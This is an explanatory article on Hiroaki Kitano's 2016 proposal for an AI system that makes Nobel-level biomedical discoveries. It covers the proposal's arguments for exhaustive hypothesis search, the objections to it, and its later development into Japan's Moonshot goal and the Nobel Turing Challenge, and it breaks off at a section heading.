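# Kitano's 2016 proposal for an AI that makes Nobel-level discoveries

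## What Kitano proposed in 2016, and why

In the spring of 2016, the Japanese computer scientist Hiroaki Kitano published *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond* in AI Magazine. He asked AI researchers to take on a new grand challenge, which was to build an AI system that makes major, Nobel-level discoveries in biomedicine. A grand challenge is a hard, easily understood public goal that guides the work of many groups for years. Kitano argued that biologists now faced more data and more complicated objects of study than human minds can handle. He saw science as a cottage industry that still depended on individual intuition and had yet to go through its industrial revolution.

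Kitano had worked in both AI and biology. As a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University from 1988 to 1994, he built data-driven AI systems on massively parallel computers. This work won him the Computers and Thought Award, a prize for young AI researchers. He joined Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL) in 1993 and has run it since 2011. Sony CSL's profile, *Hiroaki Kitano*, also credits him with helping to define systems biology, which studies living things as systems of many interacting parts. He is the founding president of the RoboCup Federation, which organises robot soccer.

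He also made the proposal to Japanese readers in the March 2016 issue of the journal *Jinkō Chinō* ("Artificial Intelligence"). That article overlaps heavily with the English one but includes a fuller design and several statements that the English text lacks. Japan's Cabinet Office has since reprinted both articles in *ビジョナリーからの提案* ("Proposals from Visionaries"), a dossier by 北野 (Kitano), 小林 and colleagues for its Moonshot research programme.

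### Grand challenges and RoboCup

A grand challenge is useful indirectly. Few people need a machine that plays chess, but a group that sets out to beat the world champion has to invent methods that others can use elsewhere. Kitano begins with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Other fields later used search algorithms and parallel-computing techniques from chess research. IBM then built Watson to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, where a question can be about anything and the answer has to come in real time. Watson beat the human champions, and IBM took the technology into industry and medicine. Kitano's newest example was a program that had just succeeded at Go by combining deep learning, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and tree search.

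All of these projects aim to exceed human ability. Kitano contrasts them with the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. On the commercial side, he says bluntly in the Japanese article that anyone who wants an AI with human abilities can hire a human. He adds that a faithfully humanlike machine might also make human mistakes and show human tactlessness, which the people who ask for one seldom have in mind.

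Kitano is a founder of RoboCup, which dates from 1997. Its goal is to build a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots that can beat the most recent winners of the FIFA World Cup by 2050. Kitano emphasizes what it has already produced. Kiva Systems, a warehouse-automation company, grew largely out of the technology of Cornell University's team in the Small Size League. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012, for about 80 billion yen according to the Japanese article. Robots from the Rescue League, he writes, searched the World Trade Center site after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and surveyed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after its accident. His account is generous to his own project in places. For example, he describes the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US military's contest for driverless vehicles, as in a sense an offshoot of RoboCup.

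In soccer, a Tsinghua University team kept its humanoid title in Incheon, South Korea, in July 2026 using a standard commercial robot. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese team defends RoboCup 2026 title as embodied AI in sports*, reports the manufacturer's claim that leading teams can now concentrate on perception, decisions and teamwork. But the robots still play against other robots for the title.

### Machine discovery before 2016

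The idea of a program that makes discoveries was about fifty years old by 2016. Researchers call the field machine discovery. Ross King, who led the work on Adam, a robot scientist that ran its own yeast experiments, recounts the field's history in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). The founding project was DENDRAL, led by Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in medicine, at Stanford University in the 1960s and 1970s. A mass spectrometer gives chemists a pattern of fragment masses, from which they have to work out the structure of the original molecule. DENDRAL did this by searching through possible structures using rules taken from chemists, and it reached expert level at that narrow task. An extension, Meta-DENDRAL, learned such rules from examples.

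BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Gary Bradshaw, Jan Żytkow and Herbert Simon, searched tables of numbers for laws. It formed ratios, products and differences of the measured quantities until it found one that stayed constant. Given each planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P, a search of this kind arrives at Kepler's third law, that D³/P² has the same value for every planet. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO had the less well-defined task of generating new concepts, conjectures and rules of thumb. King thinks the underlying problem of how a machine can invent concepts that its designers did not give it is still unsolved.

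Kitano names all four systems (misspelling BACON as "BEACON" in both languages). In the Japanese article, he writes that they tried to rediscover known laws or were expert systems of a sort, and that they did not lead to major discoveries. He adds that later data-mining research was widely useful for finding individual correlations and causal links, but never grew into an autonomous search for the laws behind them. King judges the same record more favourably. He values BACON less for the laws it found than for breaking one part of discovery down into steps that a machine could carry out. The two views are compatible, because Kitano was counting discoveries and there were few.

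Kitano thought that what had changed most by 2016 was the resources available to such a program. Biology was producing far more data than in the DENDRAL group's time, laboratory instruments were automated and networked, and researchers had the computing power for enormous calculations. He also thought the choice of task was new. Engineers work on chess and soccer for what they learn from them, but biomedical research is worth doing for its own sake, so biologists could use each part of the system as soon as it worked.

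### The wording, the date and the aim

Kitano calls on researchers "to develop an AI system that can make major scientific discoveries in biomedical sciences", one "that is worthy of a Nobel Prize and far beyond." A later passage makes clear that the discoveries might earn the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine or be even more profound, although the wording quoted here literally describes the system as worthy of the prize. Biomedicine is the initial focus, with other fields to follow.

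Neither that sentence nor the rest of the English article in AI Magazine sets a deadline for Nobel-level discovery. The year 2050 appears only once, as the target date for RoboCup's soccer team, so any 2050 target for Nobel-level discovery comes from another source. Kitano says only that he expects a succession of medically useful results "in the near future".

In the Japanese article, Kitano sets the challenge of developing, by 2050, an AI that makes scientific discoveries of Nobel class or above, and he repeats the date when he discusses applications. Oddly, he cites the English article, then still forthcoming, for this wording, though the date appears only in the Japanese version. The date therefore goes back to the 2016 proposal, five years before the name Nobel Turing Challenge, which Sony CSL dates to 2021. The Japanese version also extends the goal from the prize in medicine to the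 prize in chemistry. Kitano would welcome work towards the physics prize but leaves it aside because the life sciences are what he knows.

Kitano also explains to Japanese readers that winning the prize is not the real aim. He chose the phrase "Nobel class" because it indicates the level of discovery he has in mind and because anybody can understand it. He wants to find out how scientific discovery works and build a system that does it autonomously, so that people can solve more of the problems they face. He says the logic is the same as RoboCup's, where the stated goal is to beat the World Cup champions and the true one is to spread the resulting technology through the world. The comparison is imperfect, though. RoboCup's goal is easier to follow because a soccer match ends in a score that both sides accept, whereas people can argue for years about whether a discovery is of Nobel class.

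### Why human cognition holds biomedicine back

Kitano's argument for starting with biomedicine is mostly about five limits on what human researchers can take in and express. He calls one of them the information horizon, by analogy with the cosmic horizon, from beyond which no light reaches us. He argues that biologists cannot see everything their field has found, because papers and data accumulate faster than anyone can read them. He puts the output at more than a million papers a year.

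The English text has no source for that number, but in the Japanese article Kitano cites "Too Much To Read", a 2014 blog post on the website of Kendrick Labs. That is a weak source, although the argument would still hold if the figure were ten times smaller. His own experience is better evidence. To map the molecular interactions in a single signalling system, such as the one around epidermal growth factor, researchers have to go through several hundred to well over a thousand papers by hand, and they cannot keep the finished map up to date.

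Don Swanson had also shown in 1986 that the unread literature holds things worth finding. As King recounts, he combined findings on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to form a new hypothesis linking fish oil to the syndrome. No publication had yet connected the two directly.

Reading everything would still not be enough, because papers leave things out. Kitano illustrates this information gap with a line from the abstract of a 2000 paper on yeast by Shimada, Gulli and Peter. In response to mating pheromones, "the Far1-Cdc24 complex is exported from the nucleus ...". Far1, Cdc24 and Msn5 are all proteins. Cdc24 helps to determine where on its surface a yeast cell will grow. *Scaffold-mediated gating of Cdc42 signalling flux* describes how Far1 keeps Cdc24 in the nucleus early in the cell's cycle, until the cell breaks Far1 down and Cdc24 gets out. During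 mating, Msn5 instead carries the two proteins out together. A person or program entering this in a database, as an arrow from one place to another, runs into four questions.

- Where does the complex go? The line mentions only the place it leaves. A biologist supplies the answer, the cytoplasm, from general knowledge.
- Where is Msn5? The line does not place it inside the nucleus or outside. A specialist would know that it works in both directions: Msn5 carries some proteins into the nucleus and others out, according to *Yeast importin-β is required for nuclear import of the Mig2 repressor*.
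- Does every form of the complex leave? Cells alter proteins by attaching phosphate groups and other chemical tags. Msn5 has a record of exporting proteins that carry phosphate, as *Whi5 Regulation by Site Specific CDK-Phosphorylation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* notes, so the tags on Far1 and Cdc24 could well matter. The line does not mention them.
- Can every form of Msn5 do the job? General knowledge of biology is no help here.

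Kitano argues that a trained reader fills in the places without noticing, but has to search the rest of the paper, or other papers and databases, to learn which forms take part. Readers can make mistakes as they fill in these details. Kitano's own Japanese translation of the line leaves out the mating pheromones, which are the condition for the export. He concedes that a machine reading the same abstract faces the same gaps. He asks for a system that can identify missing information and search for it, which requires much more than parsing sentences.

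The next difficulty is phenotyping, the description and sorting of biological abnormalities such as diseases or the effects of mutations. Doctors and biologists do this with a few features and coarse grades. Kitano draws a disease as an irregular blob on a grid of two features, each graded low, middle or high. The best description the grid allows is "middle on both", which includes some points outside the blob (false positives) and misses some inside it (false negatives). More features and finer grades improve the fit, but the categories stop meaning anything to a doctor. In the Japanese article he imagines one labelled 00101-00108. He adds that if what doctors call one disease is really some twenty diseases with similar symptoms, a drug that works against the mechanism of one will look like a failure in a trial whose patients have any of the twenty.

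Kitano uses rare diseases to show that crude categories hurt patients. He cites a survey by EURORDIS, the European alliance of rare-disease patient organisations, and says that some diagnoses took decades and almost 40% of initial diagnoses were wrong. In the book-length results (EURORDIS, 2009), 41% of respondents across eight diseases had received at least one wrong diagnosis before the right one. Among those with Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a disorder of connective tissue, the slowest quarter had waited 28 years or more for a diagnosis. Kitano's English article reports the survey fairly, but his Japanese one attaches the 40% to Marfan syndrome, another disorder of connective tissue, for which the survey found only 25%.

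More recent figures are higher. EURORDIS's *Email template for patient organisations to use* (2024) gives a misdiagnosis rate of 60% and an average of 4.7 years to diagnosis. *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (2024), the research paper on the same survey programme, also puts the average in Europe at close to five years. The newer survey covered all rare diseases and the older one only eight, so the difference does not show that diagnosis has become worse.

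The older survey fits poorly with Kitano's argument that coarse categories are to blame. Cystic fibrosis is a well-defined disease with a reliable genetic test, yet only 36% of the cystic fibrosis patients in the survey were diagnosed within three months of birth. EURORDIS thought that proper screening could bring the share close to 100%. In 18% of all cases, patients were the first to suggest a rare disease to their doctors. Finer categories would have done little for people whose doctors had not ordered an existing test or had not considered a rare disease.

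Kitano uses "cognitive bias" in a narrower sense than psychologists do. He means that people think and communicate in words, which do not fit biological reality well, so two researchers may describe the same phenomenon differently or use the same description for different things. He cites Alfred Korzybski's remark that "the map is not the territory". This problem overlaps so much with the one about phenotyping that it is hard to count as a separate limit. In the Japanese article, it leads him to a more radical idea, that the design of such a system may have to keep people out of the process as far as possible.

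The minority report problem, as Kitano calls it, arises when a few findings contradict all the others. If three papers out of a thousand disagree with the rest, they may be mistaken, or they may describe an unusual, unrecognised condition that would be an important discovery. Hardly any researcher reads all thousand, so the conflict usually goes unnoticed. A machine could find the three papers quickly, but judging them is harder because the biomedical literature contains faulty experiments and fabrication. Kitano contrasts this with the earlier grand challenges, in which programs could assume that their information was basically correct. Reading more papers does not solve the problem, and in many cases a person or a robot will have to repeat the experiment.

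Kitano believed that a few pieces of the answer already existed. He cites medical work with IBM's Watson as one that addressed the information horizon. IBM, Baylor College of Medicine and the MD Anderson Cancer Center had used Watson to mine the scientific literature and identified new modification sites on p53, a protein that helps to suppress cancer. Kitano presents this as a promising start in English, but in the Japanese article he writes that no system, Watson included, could yet gather complex biological and medical knowledge systematically and dynamically. In 2022, IBM sold the data and analytics business of its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners.

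He also cited as precedents a US defence research programme to extract the molecular mechanisms of cancer from papers automatically, and King's robot scientist. Such projects could supply components, but Kitano thought the field still needed "a clear game plan, or at the very least an initial hypothesis". His hypothesis was that discovery depends above all on how many hypotheses a system can generate and test.

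## Discovery as exhaustive search, and the objections to it

When Kitano talked about the plan, many scientists asked whether an AI could have the intuition to ask the right questions. He replied that the right question matters mainly because researchers have limited time and money and rivals may get there first, so they have to bet on a few promising ideas. If hypotheses could be generated and tested quickly enough and at little expense, a wrong guess would matter little. A machine could then work through all the logically possible hypotheses, including ones that look absurd, and scientific intuition would become obsolete. The simplest version of the argument, in the Japanese article, is that if you ask every question, the right one will be among them.

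Kitano explains lucky accidents in the same way. An accident leads to a discovery by creating experimental conditions that nobody would have chosen, and a wide enough search would reach those conditions anyway. *Nobel Turing Challenge* (Kitano, 2021) gives the example of plastics that conduct electricity. An intern in Hideki Shirakawa's laboratory mistakenly used far too high a concentration of a chemical, and a thin film formed. Shirakawa worked out how to make the film reliably and later, with Alan MacDiarmid and Alan Heeger, found how to make such a material conduct. An automated laboratory could deliberately try concentrations a thousand times the usual ones. But Shirakawa also had to notice that the film was interesting, and searching more widely does not accomplish that.

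Kitano acknowledges that the argument applies only to hypotheses a machine can test. It also depends on testing being cheap. If both conditions hold, the argument is hard to fault. The dispute is over how close biomedicine can come to meeting them.

### The closed loop

Kitano's proposed system is a closed loop, in which the result of each test changes what the system does next. The system extracts knowledge from papers and databases and uses it to generate hypotheses. It checks each hypothesis against existing knowledge and data, and robots run experiments where needed. If a hypothesis survives, the system adds it to its knowledge and uses it to generate more hypotheses. The system also has to check whether the new hypothesis contradicts anything it accepted earlier.

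Kitano's yeast example can illustrate this. From papers on Msn5, the system could hypothesize that this protein takes the Far1-Cdc24 complex out of the nucleus only when Far1 carries phosphate. If no published result settled the matter, a robot could grow yeast with a form of Far1 that cannot take up phosphate and check whether Cdc24 stayed in the nucleus. The result would change the system's confidence in the hypothesis, and therefore what it proposed about other proteins that Msn5 carries.

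In the Japanese article, Kitano draws no firm line between a hypothesis and knowledge. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim is one that a test could refute. A claim counts as knowledge if it has so far survived attempts to refute it. The system therefore has to keep a record of every test, including tests of rejected hypotheses, and reconsider earlier conclusions when the evidence changes.

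The same article has the fuller design. A core engine generates and tests hypotheses, and three groups of modules support it.

- The knowledge modules read text and images, and go looking for whatever a paper leaves out. They could sometimes predict the result of an experiment by finding one that somebody has already done, which Kitano calls "simulation without computing".
- The data modules look for correlations and causes in large datasets. Their findings can prompt a hypothesis or help to judge one.
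- The robot modules plan and run experiments. Kitano expects them to be more precise than people, and to save all their data, including failed runs that would otherwise stay in a drawer.

All of this would run on Garuda, a platform Kitano's group had already built for connecting biological software. Most of the other parts were research problems. Kitano considered hypothesis generation both the most important and the least explored, and he did not know whether people would always have to give the system its starting points. Under the diagram of components in the English article, he warns that the components are "general ideas" and do not come from a "precise technical analysis" of what the system needs. He tells Japanese readers that the methods he describes would probably cover only a small part of scientific discovery.

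### Reasoning from unreliable papers

A loop that starts from published papers also takes in their errors and fabrications. Kitano adds that other laboratories cannot reproduce many published results, yet biomedicine keeps advancing. He suggests that a large body of reports can lead to the truth even when many of them are wrong. He calls this area of uncertainty the twilight zone of scientific discovery, and drawing conclusions within it "twilight-zone reasoning".

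Kitano proposed starting from an older AI technique, the truth maintenance system, a program that records which conclusions depend on which assumptions so it can withdraw a conclusion when an assumption fails. Engineers intended one version for diagnosing faults in complicated machines, and Kitano thought it could in principle work for living things, viewed as molecular machines.

In 2021, Kitano added a way to handle contradictions. When two findings conflict, the system splits its knowledge into two internally consistent versions and keeps working with both. Later evidence may eliminate one version, or it may show that the findings hold under different conditions, in which case the system merges the two. If three papers in a thousand contradicted the rest, the system would keep a version that included their findings until somebody could test them.

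This is a sensible answer to the minority report problem, but it takes a lot of resources. Twenty unrelated conflicts, each with two sides, already allow more than a million combinations, so the system would have to drop most of them early. A consistency check also can't catch a fabricated result that agrees with everything else. Only repeating the experiment can do that, so unreliable papers add to the number of tests the system has to run.

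### The size of the search

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Suppose a laboratory wants to find out which combinations of them affect a disease, and can run a million tests a day. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n genes, here about 2 × 10⁸, so testing every pair would take about 200 days. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, or about 1.3 × 10¹², which would take about 3,650 years. Sets of four would take about 18 million years. These estimates assume one test per combination, but a real study would also vary the cell type, dose and timing.

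Kitano had conceded part of this point in 2016. In the Japanese article, he writes that generating hypotheses completely at random would be too wasteful to be practical, so the system needs constraints on what it proposes. He wants people to choose these constraints very carefully, because a hypothesis that the system never generates will never be tested. He says that setting the constraints amounts to deciding what cannot exist in the world.

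But for the laboratory to finish the triples in 200 days as well, the constraints would have to rule out all but one in about 6,700 of them beforehand. Any such constraints would depend on a judgement about which questions are worth asking, and exhaustive search was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

Kitano later answers by proposing that the system begin with a single kind of hypothesis, about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes. The system would break a large claim into smaller ones. If either mechanism A, or mechanisms B and C together, could explain a disease process, it would test A, B and C first, and break each down further if necessary. This makes the problem better defined, but it does not help with processes that depend on how a whole network behaves, such as a sudden switch from one stable state to another. Kitano says that the system would then have to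 reconstruct the network and connect the biology with mathematical concepts, which is harder.

### Chess and Go as precedents

Kitano's main evidence that brute force can work is the history of AI. In the Japanese article, he quotes the 1963 collection *Computers and Thought*, which said that for all but trivial problems brute-force computing "just won't do". Researchers expected chess programs to need human rules of thumb, but programs with enormous computing power, records of past games and a method of learning to evaluate positions overtook the best players. In speech recognition, statistical models trained on large amounts of data similarly displaced hand-written rules.

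These cases are good evidence for the value of computing power and learning, but weaker evidence for exhaustive search. Go has around 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, too many for any computer to examine. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, won because it had learned to search selectively. It used one neural network to suggest likely moves and another to estimate who was winning, and looked ahead mainly along the promising lines.

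Kitano puts more weight on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. He takes this as proof of the strength of unbiased exploration, and writes that the program explores the entire state space of Go. That space is too large for this to be literally true. AlphaGo Zero searched selectively, using judgement it had acquired from its own play. The fairer lesson for science is that a machine may develop a better sense of where to look than people have. That sense is a kind of intuition, so human intuition would matter less, but discovery would still need intuition.

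Kitano himself lists three differences between games and science. A game has a huge but finite number of positions, while the space of scientific hypotheses is open-ended and may be infinite. The state of a game is exactly defined, while scientific descriptions are often vague or wrong. Evaluating a hypothesis also usually takes more time and money than evaluating a move, because it may require an experiment. He considers all three differences manageable. The third is the most serious problem for the comparison with AlphaGo Zero, which could play as many practice games as its computers allowed and determine each result from the rules.

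### Yamanaka's 24 genes

Kitano's best example from biology is Shinya Yamanaka's discovery that a few genes can turn an ordinary body cell back into a stem cell, which can develop into many types of tissue. Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this discovery. Kitano describes the work as a search with bioinformatics followed by optimisation through experiments, and thinks an AI system could one day do the same.

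A selective search can need far fewer tests than an exhaustive one. Kazutoshi Takahashi and Yamanaka began with 24 candidate genes, chosen because they seemed important in embryonic stem cells. Testing every subset would have meant 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations. Instead, they put all 24 genes into mouse cells together, found that some of the cells changed, and then left out one gene at a time, which took 24 tests. This narrowed the set to ten genes, and another round of omissions narrowed it to four.

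The shortcut worked because the full set of genes had an effect and leaving out an important one visibly weakened that effect. If two of the genes had been able to replace each other, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, and the method could have missed both. An exhaustive search would have avoided this problem. But most of the narrowing happened before the first experiment, when the researchers used their knowledge of stem cells to go from some 20,000 genes to 24. This ruled out almost all of the nearly 7 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose four genes out of 20,000.

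### Random and guided experiments

Kitano's best reply to these objections is that a search guided by expected value can miss the most important discoveries. If a major result becomes visible only after several dull ones, researchers who always choose the most promising next step will give up before they reach it. Kitano calls this the horizon problem, and wants a system that explores regardless of how significant a result is likely to be. He compares this approach to biology's shift from measuring selected genes to measuring whole genomes, which revealed, among other things, RNA that does not code for proteins.

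Simulations give some support for this. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) describes a computer model of a scientific community, built by the cognitive scientist Marina Dubova with Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman. Simulated scientists ran experiments on an artificial world, formed theories and shared their results. Some chose experiments to confirm a theory, to refute one or to decide between two. Others chose at random and ended up with better theories. The theory-guided scientists rated their own theories highly, because they had gathered a narrow set of data that was easy to explain. In the comments on Jessica Hullman's blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022), Dubova says she and her co-authors had expected the scientists who tried to refute theories or decide between them to do best.

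Musslick, Hewson and colleagues, including Dubova, ran a test closer to real psychology in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023). Their artificial worlds were four established models of how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name ink colours and switch between tasks. A program started with ten experimental conditions, added ten more in each of 50 rounds and fitted a standard statistical model to the results. They compared choosing conditions at random with four other strategies, such as picking those where the model was least certain or most likely to be wrong. Random choice did better in eight of the 16 comparisons, equally well in seven and worse in one. It did worse on the gambling task, when compared with picking the conditions where the model was most likely to be wrong.

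In these simulations, however, somebody had already set the limits of the search, whereas Kitano's hypothesis space has no such limits. The object-sorting task allowed 4,096 conditions, and each run tried about 510. Hullman points out that anyone who samples a space at random already has at least an implicit theory of what belongs in it.

Success in the simulations also meant forming a good overall picture of the space. A scattered sample can provide that, but it is unlikely to include one particular rare combination. A laboratory that tested a million random triples of genes a day for a year would have about one chance in 3,650 of hitting a particular triple. The results, like Kitano's horizon problem, are therefore a good reason to set aside part of the budget for experiments chosen without guidance from theory, but they do not make an exhaustive search feasible. In 2021 Kitano wrote that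 such a system would still have limited resources, and that how to sample the space was among the most important research problems.

His own example of robotic success fits this more modest view. A robotic system found good conditions for growing retinal cells for medical use among 200 million possible combinations. To avoid trying most of them, it used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiments.

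### Testing as the bottleneck

Generating hypotheses easily does not help much if testing them remains slow. Kitano accepts this and writes that the speed and accuracy of experiments will decide whether the challenge succeeds. He is optimistic about automating experiments, and cites an analysis of more than 1,600 papers which found that commercially available robots could automate 86–89% of the experimental protocols. The remaining work includes connecting the steps and automating the protocols that robots cannot yet handle. Even then, robots cannot make cells grow or a disease develop much faster.

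*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly all computer-based scientific work better and more cheaply than people. The scarce things would then be physical evidence, validation, trust and the ability to choose what to pursue. The last is a difficulty for Kitano's proposal, because if a machine confirms a million small hypotheses, someone still has to find the important ones.

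His argument works best in mathematics, where a computer can generate a conjecture, search for a proof and check every step without a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues more generally that AI will speed up different fields at different rates, depending on how far each can remove its validation bottlenecks. Biomedicine is a hard case because many of its claims eventually need a clinical trial. AI can help find suitable patients, but somebody still has to treat them and wait for the outcome.

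AI can partly make up for the slowness of laboratory work. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) notes that even where physical experiments set the pace, AI can compare hypotheses with earlier results on a scale that no individual could match, and so improve the design of the next experiment. Kitano had something similar in mind with his knowledge modules. This approach reduces the number of experiments needed by making each one more informative, so it still depends on choosing them well.

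### Results that nobody understands

Kitano never required a machine to make discoveries the way people do. In the Japanese article, he expects such a machine to accumulate knowledge faster than humanity can understand it. This raises the question whether a correct result that nobody understands is a discovery at all.

The physicist Mario Krenn met the problem when he and two colleagues used AI to design gravitational-wave detectors, instruments that measure tiny distortions of space (Krenn and Champion 2026, *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*). The system produced more than a dozen designs that are, at least in theory, more sensitive than existing ones. The physicists could check the designs by calculation, but after half a year of analysis they still could not explain the general idea behind them.

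Krenn and Champion also imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the result of every particle-physics experiment and the function of every protein. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would still want to know how it reached its answers. They draw on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. By this standard, the physicists do not understand the detectors, although they can verify them.

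How much this matters depends on the kind of result. A working detector or drug is useful even if nobody can explain it. But Kitano says most discoveries in biology and medicine identify the mechanism behind a process, and a mechanism that no biologist can follow would be much harder to build on or to recognise as important.

It may be possible to close the gap. In 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, an algorithm that presents designs for quantum experiments as simplified graphs, which physicists can usually understand at once. Krenn and Champion now propose a "Teacher AI" that would explain machine-made results, answer questions and set exercises. Kitano asked for something similar on a smaller scale in 2016, when he wrote that people could work with the system only if it could explain how it had reached a hypothesis.

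### Advanced intelligence

Although Kitano described intuition as obsolete, he expected scientists to keep a role in discovery. After Deep Blue's victory, some chess players took up "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team against similar teams. Kitano called the same partnership in science "advanced intelligence". A researcher could give the system a hypothesis to test, or ask it for hypotheses that nobody had considered. He thought leading research institutions would come to rely on such systems as they already relied on automated laboratory equipment.

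The teams could include people outside science. Kitano's example is Foldit, a 2008 computer game whose players helped work out protein structures. In the Japanese article, he makes a pun on "artificial intelligence" and "population intelligence", which are both pronounced *jinkō chinō*, and wonders which will contribute more.

In the most extreme version, AI systems would coordinate the work of a network of people and other machines. Kitano did not know whether that would make civilisation more robust, through a series of major discoveries, or more fragile, because people would depend too heavily on the machines.

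## How the proposal became the Nobel Turing Challenge

In 2016 the proposal consisted of two articles by one researcher. By the end of 2023 it had a name, US Navy funding, two series of workshops and a statement of ethical principles. The wording of its goal had also changed.

Kitano presented the idea in late 2016 at a conference on the semantic web, the effort to publish data in forms that machines can interpret. The talk's abstract keeps the English article's wording, focuses on biomedicine and gives no target date. The first big change came three years later, when he proposed the idea to the Japanese government.

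### The Moonshot programme

Japan's Moonshot programme, worth about $1 billion, funds research towards ambitious long-term goals. In 2019 Kitano was one of seven people on the Visionary Council that proposed what those goals should be. His submission is in *Proposals from Visionary Council*, by Kitano, Kobayashi and colleagues, the English version of the Cabinet Office dossier. *Visionary Council on the Moonshot Research and Development Program (Third Meeting)* (Cabinet Office, 2019) lists the proposals among the handouts for 23 May 2019, so he had written it by then.

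Kitano asked for an AI system that "autonomously makes Nobel-Prize-worthy discoveries by 2050", and explained each part of the phrase. He mentioned the prize to show how difficult the target is, and included "autonomously" because a good data-analysis system would not be enough. He gave a deadline because it makes milestones easier to set.

The submission also contains the name Nobel Turing Challenge, two years before the date that Sony CSL and The Manila Times (2024) give for it. Kitano used the name there for an optional extra, an attempt to win the prize without anyone finding out that the discoverer was an AI. He called this the highest level of a Turing test. Nobel Turing Challenge became the name of the whole proposal only in 2021.

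The council announced a draft list of goals on 31 July 2019. Global Government Forum reported in *Japan sets out its goals in $1bn technological research programme* that the government planned to cut the list to between five and ten. By December there were 25 candidates, and number 18 in Kitano's slides, *Areas and Visions for Setting Moonshot Goals* (2019), was an AI that could make Nobel-level discoveries by 2050. Kitano predicted that many of the projects would get 50–80% of the way and then stall until unrelated research produced the missing breakthrough, so he wanted Japan to spend a comparable amount on basic research with no set goal.

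A working group then considered number 18 alongside robots in space and the automation of farming and construction. *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019) recommended combining them all into a single goal of robots that learn and act autonomously alongside people. The government adopted this as Goal 3 on 23 January 2020, according to the Cabinet Office. One of the targets in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* is an automated system that "aims to discover impactful scientific principles and solutions" by 2050.

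Kitano's idea therefore survived in an official goal, but without mentioning the Nobel Prize. He had argued against this in his submission, writing that a target of only "AI which makes scientific discoveries" would be useless because nobody could tell what level of discovery it meant. The word "impactful" does little to specify that level.

### London and the US Navy

At the May 2019 meeting, Kitano also recommended holding several international workshops to build a global network before the Moonshot programme began, according to the Cabinet Office's *Key Points in Opinions Visionary Council Members Expressed*. In 2020 he chaired a workshop on his own challenge at the Alan Turing Institute in London with King and Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California. Carla Gomes of Cornell University recalls in AFOSR's *AI for Humanity* (2023), the programme of a US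 Air Force research webinar, that the participants formulated an "AI Scientist Grand Challenge" there.

Some of the money came from a grant to the Turing Institute from the Office of Naval Research (ONR) Global, the international arm of the US Navy's research office. Kitano acknowledges the grant in his 2021 paper. Ayodeji Coker, a science director in ONR Global's London office, led the work with the institute, according to the University of Hawaii's *Dr. Ayodeji Coker* (2021). In October 2020 Coker gave a public talk on the project, by then called the "Nobel Turing Initiative". The announcement, the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *AI Development for Scientific Discovery* (2020), describes systems that would match or surpass the best human scientists by 2050. They would be able to choose their own reasons for research, and to understand and communicate what they found.

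### What changed between 2016 and 2021

Kitano published the full version in June 2021. The aim was now to develop AI Scientists that would do research autonomously, make major discoveries and "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". This adds autonomy and the date to the aim in the 2016 English article, replaces "worthy of" with "win", and drops the mention of biomedicine. Most of these changes date from before 2021.

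| Version | Level of discovery | "Autonomously" in the goal | Date | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English article, 2016 | Worthy of a Nobel Prize | No | None | Biomedicine first |
| Japanese article, 2016 | Nobel class or above | No, but Kitano gives it as the underlying aim | 2050 | Medicine and chemistry |
| Moonshot submission, 2019 | Worthy of a Nobel Prize | Yes | 2050 | Medicine preferred, physics and chemistry allowed |
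| Paper of 2021 | Win a Nobel Prize | Yes | 2050 | Science in general, starting with molecular biology |

Only the word "win" was really new, and Kitano did not use it consistently. The abstract of the same paper says that some of the discoveries "may be worthy" of Nobel-level recognition. The difference matters because scientists can judge whether a discovery is worthy of the prize, but only a Nobel committee can award it. Some press accounts, including Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025), wrongly date the Nobel Turing Challenge to 2016 or wrongly describe it as a prize for the successful machine.

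Kitano also divided the challenge into two goals. The first is an AI Scientist that does research with a high degree of autonomy and continuously makes large numbers of discoveries. The second is an AI Scientist that also chooses strategically what to study and can explain its methods, its reasoning, and the value and social consequences of its discoveries. A system that met both goals would be almost comparable to a top human scientist.

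Kitano expects automation to come before autonomy. He considers King's robot scientists, Adam and its successor Eve, highly automated but not autonomous, because people designed both the problem and the procedure in detail. At the next stage, a scientist might ask the system to find a way of turning one type of cell into another, and let it choose the experiments. An instruction such as "cure cancer" would be too abstract, at least at first. He admits that nobody yet knows how a system would decide for itself what to investigate.

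### From the Turing test to the Feigenbaum test

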